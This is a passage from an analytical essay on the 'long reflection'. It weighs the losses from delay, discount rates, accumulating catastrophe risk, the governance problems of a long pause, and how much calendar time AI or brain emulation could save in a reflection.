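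In a comment on Barnett's essay, David Denkenberger replied that the long-term stakes of replacement by AI would be small only if AI used the universe almost exactly as well as humans would. Barnett answered that preventing a takeover now might only delay the end of human control, in which case the difference would be brief by astronomical standards. Denkenberger responded that even a tiny chance of keeping control permanently would still make the stakes astronomical.

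The same disagreement applies to moral reflection. If the values people choose before settlement soon stop having any effect, neither a slow reflection nor a fast one can improve the distant future, and Barnett's argument is a reason to skip both. If the first settlers' values persist, which is a premise of the lock-in argument, the distant future is more predictable in this respect than ordinary policy analysis suggests.

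A pause could also last longer than anyone intended. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that pausing AI development now would probably scare off investors and make it hard to restart. People alive today could then lose the benefits of superintelligence altogether, which wolajacy considers worse than a moderate existential risk.

### Discounting the future

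Economists often give future benefits less weight than present ones. Part of the reason may be that later people will be richer, or that a catastrophe may prevent them from existing. The risk of catastrophe is already counted in the background hazard, *h*, so including it in a discount rate would count it twice. The rest of the discount is pure time preference, which means caring less about something only because it happens later.

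At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, a thousand-year pause removes 99.995 percent of the value of everything that follows. At 0.01 percent, it removes 9.5 percent, about 500,000 times the physical loss over that time. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that some discounting would not change the conclusion that the waste is enormous. That may well be true, but discounting greatly shortens the delay worth accepting to reduce existential risk. In his paper, a reduction of one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. It is worth about 100 years at a discount rate of 0.01 percent and only one year at 1 percent.

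Discounting also gives almost no weight to most of the universe. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is 2.5 million light years away. Even at a discount rate of 0.01 percent a year, a good enjoyed there on arrival is worth about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ of the same good today. If settlers spread out from Earth at a steady speed, the number of stars they hold grows with the cube of time, while each star's discounted value shrinks exponentially. At a discount rate *δ*, the total discounted value per year peaks 3/*δ* years after they set out, which is 300 years at 1 percent and 30,000 years at 0.01 percent. Someone who discounts at these rates therefore cares mainly about nearby stars and hardly at all about an irreversible mistake in a distant galaxy.

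This weakens the case for any reflection on what to do with those galaxies. At a rate of 1 percent a year, ten years of reflection must improve the nearby future by about 10 percent to make up for the delay, and four weeks must improve it by slightly less than 0.1 percent. This rate strongly favours a fast reflection, or none at all if people expect to learn little. At 0.01 percent, ten years must improve the nearby future by only 0.1 percent, though a reflection lasting millennia would still require a much larger improvement.

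In Bostrom's 2026 models, discounting sometimes favours waiting. If superintelligence makes life longer but no better, its main benefit lies centuries away while the danger of launching is immediate. A 3 percent discount rate then lengthens the eight-month delay in the earlier example to 2.6 years. If life after launch is much better, discounting favours launching sooner, because people miss that better life during every year they wait. The same is probably true of settling space, since each year of a settled future could contain far more of value than a year on Earth.

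Few utilitarians defend pure time preference, partly because of its consequences over long periods. At a rate of 1 percent a year, preventing one death today is worth more than preventing 20,000 deaths a thousand years from now. A rate of 0.01 percent avoids such extreme results within recorded history, but not over a million years.

### When more galaxies add little

Delay does much less harm on a moral view that puts an upper limit on value. Suppose the value of settling *N* galaxies well is *N*/(*N* + 1). The first galaxy provides half of all possible value, and 99 galaxies provide 99 percent. After a delay of ten billion years, about four billion of the 20 billion reachable galaxies would remain, and the loss would be only two parts in ten billion. Extinction would still lose all the value, so nearly all the expected loss from waiting comes from the risk of extinction.

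A ceiling on value also reduces the need for reflection. If a few well-governed galaxies supply most of the possible value, a civilization could divide the galaxies among all the plausible moral views, much as in MacAskill's compromise, and lose little. It would need to reflect long enough to draw up a reasonable list and prevent any one view from getting everything, but it would not need to find the correct view first. The strategy works less well if suffering has no ceiling, because some shares might go to views whose adoption would cause suffering on a vast scale. A long wait would be worthwhile to identify those views beforehand.

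In 2003, Bostrom considered a mixed view in which diversity is part of what is good, but increases less and less as the population grows. He argued that delay would still waste an enormous amount if some significant part of the good kept adding up with population. If both parts are measured on the same scale, the part without a ceiling eventually becomes far larger than the other. The waste rate then returns to roughly 10⁻¹⁰, so a ceiling makes a large difference only if it applies to nearly everything of value.

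An upper limit on value also makes a risky shortcut less attractive. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner deciding whether to accept AI that would greatly speed up economic growth but might cause extinction. A parameter, *θ*, sets how quickly extra consumption loses value. When *θ* is 0.7 or 1, the benefit from consumption can grow without limit, and the planner is much more willing to accept the risk. When *θ* is 1.5 or 2, the benefit has an upper limit, and the planner accepts almost no risk. If a fast reflection first requires a dangerous step to superintelligence, someone with bounded values should prefer the slow route unless it is comparably risky.

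Bostrom's 2026 models also apply diminishing returns to a person's whole life, and the best delays are still fairly short. But the curvature is mild. At the paper's middle setting of 0.26, before any discounting, a life 35 times as long is still about 14 times as valuable. The models therefore don't cover the case where very long lives are hardly better than ordinary ones.

Bostrom separately discusses the "full cup" view, which holds that dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. Present people would then lose far less from a pause, provided they could still live out a normal lifespan. Bostrom rejects the view because people who hold it may be confusing age itself with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. In one study he cites, more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year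 for excellent health.

### Comparing the views

The table gives each view's yearly loss from delay as a share of what that view values. A higher loss means a stronger preference for a fast reflection over a slow one. The third column gives the length of delay that would cancel out the benefit of a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk.

| View | Yearly loss | Delay worth one percentage point | Reason to skip reflection |
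|---|---|---|---|
| Value adds up, no discounting | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 53 million years | Almost none |
| Present people only, ageing uncured | 0.8% | 1.3 years | Strong if it takes decades, weak if it takes weeks |
| Present people only, ageing cured | 0.07% or less | 14 years or more | Weak for a reflection of a few years |
| Discounting at 1% | 1% | 1 year | Strong if it takes decades, weak if it takes weeks |
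| Discounting at 0.01% | 0.01% | 100 years | Weak unless it takes millennia |
| Value has a ceiling | close to zero | over 10 billion years | Moderate, if dividing the galaxies is safe |

Someone unsure which view is right could average the yearly losses, weighted by how credible each view seems. A credence of 1 percent in the second row would add 0.008 percent a year, about 400,000 times the physical waste rate. But this method treats the stakes as equally large on every view. A total utilitarian would object that 10⁴⁶ future lives outweigh eight billion present ones. If the undecided person adds up lives instead of shares, the first row dominates the total, and the proportional loss from delay is again very small.

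## Dangers that build up during a long pause

During a long pause, the chance that a disaster ends civilization usually matters far more than the galaxies that pass out of reach. If the background hazard *h*, the yearly chance of such a disaster, stays constant, the chance of surviving a pause of *T* years is

*S* = e^(−*hT*)

and the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − *S*. When *hT* is small, this is almost the same as *hT*, so a pause twice as long is about twice as dangerous.

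| Yearly hazard | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1,000,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ (one in a million per century) | 0.001% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 10⁻⁶ (1 in 10,000 per century) | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
| 0.0018 (one in six per century) | 84% | over 99.9999% | certain |

The middle row uses roughly the risk that Ord assigns in *The Precipice* to all natural causes together. The bottom row applies Ord's estimate for the next hundred years, one in six, to every century. Ord proposes lowering that risk before the reflection starts, so the row shows what would happen if this first step failed. Jebari and Adler (2025) do the same calculation in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* and also get a risk of 84 percent over a thousand years.

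The lowest of these hazards is about 50 times the waste rate of 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the highest is nearly ten million times that rate. Receding galaxies would become the bigger loss only if the hazard fell below about one in five billion per year.

A danger counts in full against waiting if finishing earlier would have ended it. Settling other stars would end the danger from asteroid strikes, because people elsewhere would survive them. But suppose a danger threatened settlers as much as people on Earth, and would disappear by 2500 whether the reflection was long or fast. Finishing in 2100 would not avoid it, so it would be no reason to hurry.

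### Natural risks

Part of *h* comes from asteroids, volcanoes and other hazards that existed long before technology. Nobody can directly measure the rate of human extinction, so Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, inferred a limit from how long humans have already survived. If the yearly risk were *μ*, the chance of surviving *t* years would be e^(−*μt*). A high *μ* would make humanity's long survival very unlikely, so that survival is evidence against a high *μ*.

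*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. The chance of surviving that long would be 10 percent at a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 87,000, and about one in a million at a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the true yearly risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. The genus *Homo* has lasted about two million years. If that whole record counts, the yearly risk that gives a 10 percent chance of survival falls to 1 in 870,000, just above Ord's figure of one in a million per year. Over a pause of 10,000 years, yearly limits of 1 in 14,000, 1 in 87,000 and 1 in 870,000 would allow total risks of up to about 50, 11 and 1 percent, respectively.

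Survivorship bias could make these limits too low. Only a species that has lasted long enough to develop science can ask the question, so it might find a long record of survival however dangerous its world was. To test this, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues added a step that humans must reach before they can study their own past. In the simplest version, the step has the same chance of happening every year. Even if it would normally take billions of years, the limits rise by less than a factor of two, because the few species that reached the step in a very dangerous world would have reached it early. With a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, they would typically look back on about a thousand years of survival, far short of 200,000.

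The bias is severe only if science takes a nearly fixed time to develop, close to 200,000 years. Human survival would then be no evidence that extinction risk is low. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, because it requires near certainty that no group of humans could have developed science earlier. Some communities in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour was widespread in Europe and western Asia. Fossils of other species also fit the limits. A typical mammal species has a yearly extinction risk of at most about two in a million, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years.

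The actual natural risk may be much lower than any of these upper bounds. Among the known hazards listed by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, an asteroid at least five kilometres across hits the Earth about every 6 million years, and lava floods of the kind linked to mass extinctions happen about every 32 million. Dangerous supernovae and gamma-ray bursts are rarer still. If every one of these events killed everyone, the total risk would be about 2 in 10 million per year, or 0.2 percent over 10,000 years. Very large volcanic eruptions are more frequent, perhaps one every 17,000 years, but people have survived them. Communities in South Africa thrived before and after the worst eruption of the past two million years, 74,000 years ago. *Extinction of the human species* points out that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill nearly everyone across all the environments where people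 live.

The survival record covers only extinction, and only dangers that have stayed constant or shrunk over human history. It sets no limit on the risk from nuclear war, engineered plagues or AI, or on the risk of a collapse from which civilization never recovers. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk of extinction that year would have been more than four times the highest of the three limits. Modern conditions can also make natural events worse, for example if a government mistakes a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. Natural risk is probably low enough for a pause of 10,000 years, so the safety of such a pause depends mainly on dangers that people create.

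### Risk from waiting and risk from acting

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) divides these dangers into two kinds. State risk is the human-made part of the background hazard, and it lasts as long as people live with a given set of technologies. A world with nuclear weapons, for instance, runs some risk of nuclear war every year. Transition risk is the one-time risk from developing a new technology.

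A civilization that stopped for good at today's level of technology would eventually suffer a catastrophe if it faced any constant background hazard above zero, because the risk adds up over time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returned the world to 1924. The yearly hazard might be lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If history kept repeating, one of those standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

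Waiting does not by itself reduce a transition risk. If building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk today, it will carry the same risk in a thousand years unless people use the time to make it safer or decide not to build it. The speed of progress also doesn't affect transition risk if the future contains a fixed series of dangerous experiments, each equally risky whenever it happens. Slower progress does lower transition risk when rapid experimentation makes each experiment more dangerous, but even then the safest rate of progress is above zero if existing technologies carry any risk. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage on this case of riskier rapid experimentation from the December 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper.

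In the revised paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes total risk is usually positive and may well be high, because progress brings protective technologies and richer societies will pay more for safety. This is a strong argument against pausing all research, but a much weaker one against Ord's version, in which most research continues. The 2024 paper acknowledges that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may lower the risk from pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

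### What existential security demands

Ord wants humanity to reach existential security before it begins its long reflection. This requires existential risk to keep falling or to be so small that it adds up to little over the whole future. At a constant risk of 1 percent per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, only 5 percent of the time it has already survived.

*The Precipice* gives an example of a falling risk. Suppose the risk is 1 percent in the first century and drops by a tenth in each century after that, to 0.9 percent, 0.81 percent and so on. The risks for all centuries add up to only 10 percent, and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is about 90.5 percent. The total could also stay low with a constant risk, if that risk were small enough. If the future had a natural limit of a trillion years and the risk stayed at 1 in 100 trillion per year, the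 total would be about 1 percent.

If risk falls over time as in Ord's schedule, a reflection that started immediately would take place during the most dangerous period. The chance of a catastrophe in the first thousand years would be 6.3 percent, and all the time after that would add only 3.2 percentage points. A civilization that had survived the first thousand years could therefore extend its reflection to 10,000 years at little extra risk.

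A constant hazard limits the length of the pause much more strictly. A civilization willing to accept a 1 percent risk over its whole reflection could pause for 1,000 years if the annual hazard *h* were 10⁻⁵, for 10,000 years if it were 10⁻⁶, and for a million years if it were 10⁻⁸. MacAskill's million years would require a total hazard a hundred times smaller than Ord's estimate of natural risk alone. If Ord's estimate is right, people would have to prevent most natural disasters as well as human-caused ones.

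### How later dangers reduce the value of safety

Preventing one catastrophe is worth less if another is likely to follow. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that many estimates leave this out. For example, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by a relative 1 percent. They assumed that humanity would otherwise survive for a million years, and in one of their models each year of life saved cost between $18 and $50. When Thorstad adds a total risk of 20 percent per century from all causes, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending reduces biological risk only in this century, the cost is between $35,000 and $100,000.

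*High risk, low reward*, another of Thorstad's papers, explains the effect with a simple model. If each century of human life has value *v* and carries a risk *r* of extinction, the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. The future is worth four centuries of life if *r* is 20 percent, and almost a thousand if *r* is 0.1 percent. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* gains only *fv*, whatever *r* is. So someone who thinks the risk is high now can believe that preventing extinction has astronomical value only if they also accept the "time of perils" hypothesis, that the risk will soon fall to a very low level.

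The value of cutting this century's risk depends greatly on how soon the dangerous period ends. The table gives the paper's figures for a cut of one tenth, assuming the risk is 20 percent per century during that period and 0.1 percent per century afterwards.

| Length of the dangerous period | Value of the reduction, in centuries of human life |
|---|---|
| 200 years | 16 |
| 500 years | 8.3 |
| 1,000 years | 2.8 |
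| 2,000 years | 0.4 |
| 5,000 years | 0.1 |

If a long reflection began in the dangerous period and people did nothing to shorten that period, the reflection would almost certainly end in catastrophe before anyone could use its conclusions. It therefore has to take place in a world that is already safe, or people have to make the world safe within a few centuries.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall far enough. Cutting it from one in six per century to one in a million would be a reduction of about 170,000-fold. Ord hopes humanity will become wiser, partly by acquiring collective virtues such as unity and patience. *High risk, low reward* replies that unity could not reduce the risk nearly enough. India and China each contain more than 15 percent of the world's people, so a united world would have less than seven times as many citizens to protect as either of them has now. For a country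 with 5 percent, the factor would be 20, still far short of 170,000. Greater patience would also help, but voters might reject a government much more patient than they are.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner base their argument on rising wealth instead. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so a sensible government would spend a growing share of income on safety. In their model, this spending can lower the hazard fast enough to give humanity some chance of surviving indefinitely. Thorstad criticized an earlier version of the argument because governments may not be sensible, and because safety technology can be dangerous too. For example, someone could use an asteroid deflection system to steer an asteroid towards the Earth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their current model holds up against his criticism, though it still assumes that governments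 make reasonable choices. Thorstad does not discuss whether superintelligence might end the dangerous period, so his doubts do not settle whether a plan that depends on superintelligence would work.

Humanity would also have to keep risks low throughout the reflection, which would span more than 300 generations if it lasted 10,000 years. Each generation would be tempted to take profitable risks, since most of the loss would fall on people born later and earlier generations could not punish it. Even one reckless century could outweigh many careful ones. If people ran a one-in-ten risk this century, averaging one in a million per century would require about 100,000 later centuries with no risk at all.

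### Whether a pause needs a world government

A government strong enough to enforce such restraint could itself become a danger. In October 2021, Hanson based an objection to the long reflection on this point. He started from the observation that people's choices, expectations and desires tend to change together, so many small decisions can add up within a few decades to a change that is extremely hard to reverse. Such changes are normal and can happen without anyone launching a starship.

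Preventing all irreversible change for centuries would take much more control than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, because the ban would reach into most of ordinary life. Nuclear wars and pandemics are unusual events that governments can watch for separately. Hanson thinks that whatever body enforced the ban would deserve the name "world government".

The ban would also change what people wanted. After a few generations, most people would be used to a static world devoted to discussing values, and many would come to see it as ideal. Ending the reflection would presumably require a strong consensus, since its purpose is to prevent hasty decisions. A small group that preferred the static world could then keep the reflection from ending, perhaps forever, which would be the kind of lock-in the pause was meant to prevent.

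Even a small chance that the pause becomes permanent adds up over time. If the chance is one in a thousand per century, it adds 10⁻⁵ to the yearly hazard, ten times Ord's estimate of natural risk, and comes to nearly 10 percent over 10,000 years. For a total utilitarian, a permanent pause would be almost as bad as extinction, because nearly all the potential value lies in galaxies that nobody would ever settle. People who care more about those living on Earth might find it tolerable.

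Ord's version would hold back only radical steps such as building superintelligence, so in 2026 he called the objection a straw man. His reply answers much of it, because people could go on changing their economies, religions and customs, and nobody would have to police everyday life. Hanson had already accepted that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time, so he and Ord disagree less than the word "crazy" in Hanson's title suggests. They still disagree about how long the pause should last, since Ord would ideally allow thousands of years.

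It would be hard to stop everyone on Earth from building superintelligence for that long. The narrower tools that Ord would permit would keep improving, and the gap between permitted and forbidden systems would shrink. Inspectors would have to watch more and more closely, and a single group that evaded them might end the pause. Similar problems would arise with starships once they became cheap. Ord's version needs much less control than the one Hanson describes, but probably more than any international body has ever had.

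Under this reply, ordinary irreversible change would still happen. If customs and values can drift freely for three thousand years, people may lose options that the reflection was supposed to keep open. Ord seems willing to accept this, because the moral progress of the last three thousand years came from the same unplanned process. An informal process would also have no constitution requiring consensus to end it, so a permanent veto would be less likely. But Ord does not explain who would decide that the reflection was over, or how they would stop others from deciding sooner.

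Humans lived through long stretches of prehistory in which technology hardly changed, so they can evidently tolerate stasis. Those periods ended, which may suggest that a long pause would too, but nobody was trying to stop technology from changing.

A world government might also remove some of the dangers of waiting. Jebari and Adler argue that a "world system of governance", which could range from a voluntary union of states to a single world state, would reduce the risk of war between great powers and of arms races in which governments neglect safety. The Soviet Union's bioweapons programme, for example, could produce up to 90 tons of weaponized smallpox, and it accidentally released anthrax in 1979. A world system could also stop countries from leaving disaster prevention to others. Jebari and Adler do not estimate how far the risk would fall. They think such a system may well arise without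 any plan for a long reflection, and cite a guess by Alexander Wendt, a scholar of international relations, that a world state will exist within about 200 years.

A design by the political scientist Daniel Deudney avoids putting one government in charge by requiring several separate authorities to agree before anyone can use weapons of mass destruction. This would protect people from a dictator, but if ending a temporary pause for reflection required the same kind of agreement, each authority would have the veto that Hanson fears.

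### Whether people would still reason well

Even a pause that ends on time could leave people worse at moral reasoning than when they started. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* considers a pause with little economic growth, little war and no settlement of space. It argues that commerce, engineering and even war reward people who understand the world and punish those who do not. Without these pressures, ideas might spread mainly because they are enjoyable to believe or useful for shaming opponents. The essay's examples are Japan, which made no great advance that the author knows of during the centuries when it was closed to most foreigners, and modern universities, which the author considers more vulnerable than businesses to fashionable errors.

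The essay also predicts that politics would become more bitter without growth. When total wealth is fixed, one group can gain only if another loses, and people use moral arguments to fight for a larger share. They might write a great deal of moral philosophy whose real purpose is to show that they deserve more.

The examples of Japan and the universities are weak evidence for a claim about the next ten thousand years, and the essay admits that MacAskill never clearly calls for an end to growth. Economic growth would probably have to be slow during a reflection that long anyway. An economy that grew by 2 percent a year would be about 400 million times as large after 1,000 years and 10⁸⁶ times as large after 10,000, a factor greater than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Settling the galaxy would not help for long, because the volume that settlers can reach grows only with the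 cube of time. A civilization that skipped the reflection would therefore face the same problem fairly soon, so slow growth is only a weak reason to hurry.

Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, suggests that moral philosophy may need people who face real situations, and that a reflection cut off from them would be more like thinking in a vacuum. A comment on the essay about stagnation describes one way this could happen. Many people become committed altruists out of a kind of desperation about the state of the world, so people might form quite different values if the worst problems had been solved or put on hold before the reflection began. Those values would partly be a product of the pause, though the commenter does not claim they would be worse.

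There might also be far fewer people to do the thinking than the ten billion MacAskill imagined. Thorstad cites projections in which fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman and only another 20 to 30 billion people are ever born. Each generation would be about a sixth smaller than the last, and roughly 20 million people would be left after a thousand years. People would have a long time to notice and respond, so this decline is far from certain, but a plan that lasts for millennia needs a way to maintain the population.

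If any of these worries is right, a slow reflection would reach less reliable conclusions than its supporters assume. A fast reflection would then have a lower standard to meet, and its shortcut error would be smaller.

### Whether security can come before better judgment

Ord compares the first phase to firefighting. People should put out the current fires and build good defences before they start to reflect. Dai objects in *The Long (Self-)Correction* that people would keep starting new fires. Dai argues that they are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and mostly don't notice this. Flattery and plausible arguments can easily mislead them. Much of what they do is compete for status, though they rarely discuss this when they plan for the future.

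People would still have these flaws even after the world had dealt with nuclear weapons and engineered plagues. Dai therefore counts locking in a mistake and ending the reflection early out of overconfidence as existential risks in their own right, because either could permanently destroy most of humanity's potential.

Ord's definition of existential security seems to support Dai, because it requires the total risk from all causes to be low, and a permanent moral mistake is one of those causes. If human flaws make such a mistake likely, humanity is not secure until it has largely corrected those flaws. Ord concedes that removing every trap before reflecting is a simplification, but still thinks the order is roughly right because most traps would develop slowly enough for people to learn about and avoid them.

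That is plausible for something like a gradual decline in open debate, which critics could spend decades resisting. It is less convincing for overconfidence, because overconfident people are bad at noticing that they have a problem. A decision to end the reflection early could also take effect within a few years.

Ord is sympathetic to Dai's diagnosis but not fully convinced, and is unsure how to give a clear meaning to the claim that humans are bad at philosophy. One commenter thought the most important flaw was that humans are bad at cooperating on a large scale over long periods, which Dai mentions only in passing. Without such cooperation, people could not contain the physical dangers or protect a long process of correction. The same commenter warned that the desire for status may be what motivates most people to do anything at all, so removing it could do more harm than good.

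The two positions are easier to reconcile if physical risk is separated from the risk of a permanent moral mistake. Governments can dismantle nuclear weapons and improve their defences against pandemics without agreeing on a theory of value, so much of the physical risk can come down first, as Ord proposes. The moral risk would fall only as people's judgment improved. The overall hazard would then fall roughly as in Ord's schedule, with most of the danger near the beginning. On that schedule, shortening a reflection from 10,000 years to 2,000 would avoid only about one percentage point of risk. Finishing within a decade would avoid much more only if people's judgment improved just as quickly, because otherwise they would settle the universe with the flaws that worry Dai.

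## How much calendar time a fast reflection saves

A fast reflection needs calendar time for two things: building the machines that do the thinking, and the thinking itself. If the machines take *B* years to build, the reflection takes *Y* subjective years and the speedup is *s*, the total is

*T* = *B* + *Y*/*s*

The table gives the result for a reflection of 10,000 subjective years, first for the thinking alone and then with 30 years added for building the machines.

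| Speedup | Thinking alone | With 30 years of building | Share of the 10,000 years saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 years | 1,030 years | 89.7% |
| 1,000 | 10 years | 40 years | 99.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 4 days | 30 years | 99.7% |

A speedup of ten saves nearly nine tenths of the wait, and going from a thousand to a million saves only another ten years. Very high speeds therefore add little for someone worried about receding galaxies or a hazard that builds up over millennia. The extra ten years matter mainly to those who give priority to people alive now, about 8 percent of whom would die in a decade if nobody cured ageing.

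### Thinking faster and thinking in parallel

Dividing *Y* by *s* assumes one line of thought that runs *s* times faster. A computer can also run many minds side by side. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, calls the first kind of acceleration "depth" and the second "breadth".

Running many copies of a mind at once helps when a question splits into parts that they can answer in any order. A million copies could each examine one objection to totalism or search one theory for contradictions. Engineers can copy an AI's memory along with its code, so each copy could start with everything the original had learned.

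When each step of a reflection depends on the last, the reflection needs more subjective time in sequence, and adding minds can't replace it. Philosophers could reply to Kant's ethics only after he wrote it, and others could answer those replies only after reading them. Someone who wants to know whether a new conviction will survive twenty years of living by it has to live through those twenty years, at least in subjective time. A million minds thinking for one year each produce a million years of thought, but none of their arguments has had more than a year to develop.

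Mathematics shows how much breadth can do. Genewein and colleagues' list of recent AI results includes hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated in a single batch, and OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. Many of the manuscripts came in a form that a computer can check, so nobody has to debate whether their proofs are correct, but moral philosophers have no such check for their arguments.

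Extra minds also duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, assume that the pace of research is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power 0.75. A hundred times as many researchers would make progress only about 30 times as fast.

### Emulated people

Emulation could fit more subjective years of reflection into each calendar year, but probably not many more at first. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, puts the speed limit on present hardware at about five times human speed. At that rate, 10,000 subjective years would take 2,000 calendar years.

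The speed of a brain simulation is limited because software updates every neuron in steps of 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, and all the processors must finish one step before any of them starts the next. At human speed they have 100 microseconds per step, and at a speedup of *s* they have 100/*s*. The memo assumes about 20,000 processors as powerful as Nvidia's H100 AI chip, roughly the number needed to hold the state of all the brain's connections in memory. Each chip needs about 11 microseconds to update its share of the neurons. At five times human speed, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 for the chips to exchange signals. At ten times, a step lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short for the chips to update their neurons. At 100 times, it lasts one microsecond, about as long as a single message takes to cross the network and return.

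Better machines could raise the limit a great deal. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second, and light travels three million times faster. If signal delay were the only constraint, a computer the size of a brain could therefore run up to about three million times faster than a brain. A computer 150 metres across, about a thousand times the width of a brain, could run only up to about 3,000 times faster.

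Energy would be a problem well before that. A brain uses about 20 watts, while 20,000 H100s, at up to 700 watts each, would draw up to 14 megawatts. With equally efficient chips, an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would need 2.8 gigawatts, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors. At a million times human speed, it would need about four fifths of the electricity the world now generates.

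Running 20,000 of these chips costs about $40,000 an hour, so 10,000 subjective years for one person would cost about $700 billion at five times human speed. If computing per dollar kept improving by a factor of 1.5 a year, the long-run rate that Genewein and colleagues give for hardware, the cost would fall to about $12 billion in ten years. MacAskill's debate among ten billion people would still need 2 × 10¹⁴ chips, two million times the world stock projected in the memo for the end of 2027.

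Nobody is close to emulating a person. Researchers have built basic models of nearly all the neurons in a roundworm and a fruit fly, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. Dueweke (2025) reported a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion connections. The simulation cannot reproduce any particular mouse, because nobody has mapped every connection in a mouse's brain. The largest simulation described in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* had 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as a human brain, and ran in 2024 at about 1/120 of real-time speed. At that speed, 10,000 subjective years would take about 1.2 million calendar years.

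*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) says the main shortage is of experimental data. Mapping a brain's connections cost about $16,000 per neuron in 1986 and may cost about $1 per neuron by 2030. At that price, mapping a human brain would still cost $86 billion. Another method, which also destroys the brain, swells the tissue until ordinary optical microscopes can resolve the connections. The 2026 memo estimates that an optimized version of this method might cost around $4 billion.

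Even a perfect map of a brain would not be enough to emulate reflection. Most simulations keep the strength of each connection fixed, so the simulated brain might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form memories or learn, which it would need to do to change its mind. Scientists know little about how connections change over hours and days in a living brain, and slightly wrong rules for those changes might affect an emulation the way years of taking a drug affect a person. For reasons like these, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calls long reflection the hardest case to emulate, speed up and validate.

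In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons guesses that the first human emulation will arrive by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, but allows for a further delay of 20 to 50 years. According to the memo, if human-level AI already existed, the work could take about a year, or six months with a lot of luck. It could hardly go faster, because neurons grown in a laboratory take months to mature and a brain takes weeks to prepare for scanning. Even a 75-year wait would be short compared with the 2,000 years that an emulation limited to five times human speed would spend thinking.

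### Predicting a debate that nobody runs

Predicting the result of the reflection might avoid the *Y*/*s* term. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) showed how to define a long deliberation precisely enough that an AI could aim at its result without carrying out the deliberation.

The definition describes a hypothetical person with unlimited time and a computer far more powerful than any real one, and whatever that person finally decides determines the AI's goal. Because the definition is mathematical, the goal is as definite as the last digit of 7 to the millionth power, even if no one ever computes it.

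A prediction can be much quicker than the process it predicts. For example, finding the last digit of 7 to the millionth power doesn't require writing out the whole number, which has more than 845,000 digits. The last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the order 7, 9, 3, 1, and a million is divisible by four, so the last digit is 1.

Some conclusions of ethical debate may be easy to foresee, even though the debate has no known pattern of this kind. Almost any thoughtful person would want humanity to survive and keep its options open while they worked out the rest. An AI could act on that immediately, then improve its estimate of the other conclusions by observing people and asking them questions. The time required would depend on how hard those conclusions were to predict.

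If the harder conclusions had no shortcut, the AI could learn them only by running the debate. The calendar time would again be *Y*/*s*, and the imaginary computer might be too powerful for any real machine to imitate. Christiano thought the formalization was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without caveats, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He has also considered leaving unsolved philosophy to AI more directly. In *Indirect decision theory*, he was not convinced that people need to work out the theory of rational choice themselves first.

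### Handing the work to AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse offer the most detailed model of how quickly AI could do intellectual work. They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers who would contribute as much. Computing power for training has grown about 4.5-fold a year and better algorithms add a factor of 3, so they estimate that running an AI of a given ability takes about a tenth as much computing power each year as the year before. The computing power available for running AI also grows 2.5-fold a year. Together these increase AI research effort about 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by at most 4 percent.

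They expect fast growth to continue after AI matches the total effort of human researchers. In their conservative scenario, power shortages stop training runs from getting any bigger, and AI effort grows 5-fold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. In the aggressive scenario, AI speeds up its own improvement, and effort grows 25-fold a year, or about 10¹⁴-fold in a decade. Fitting a century of technological progress into ten years would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold. Even the conservative scenario exceeds that, producing over 300 years of progress.

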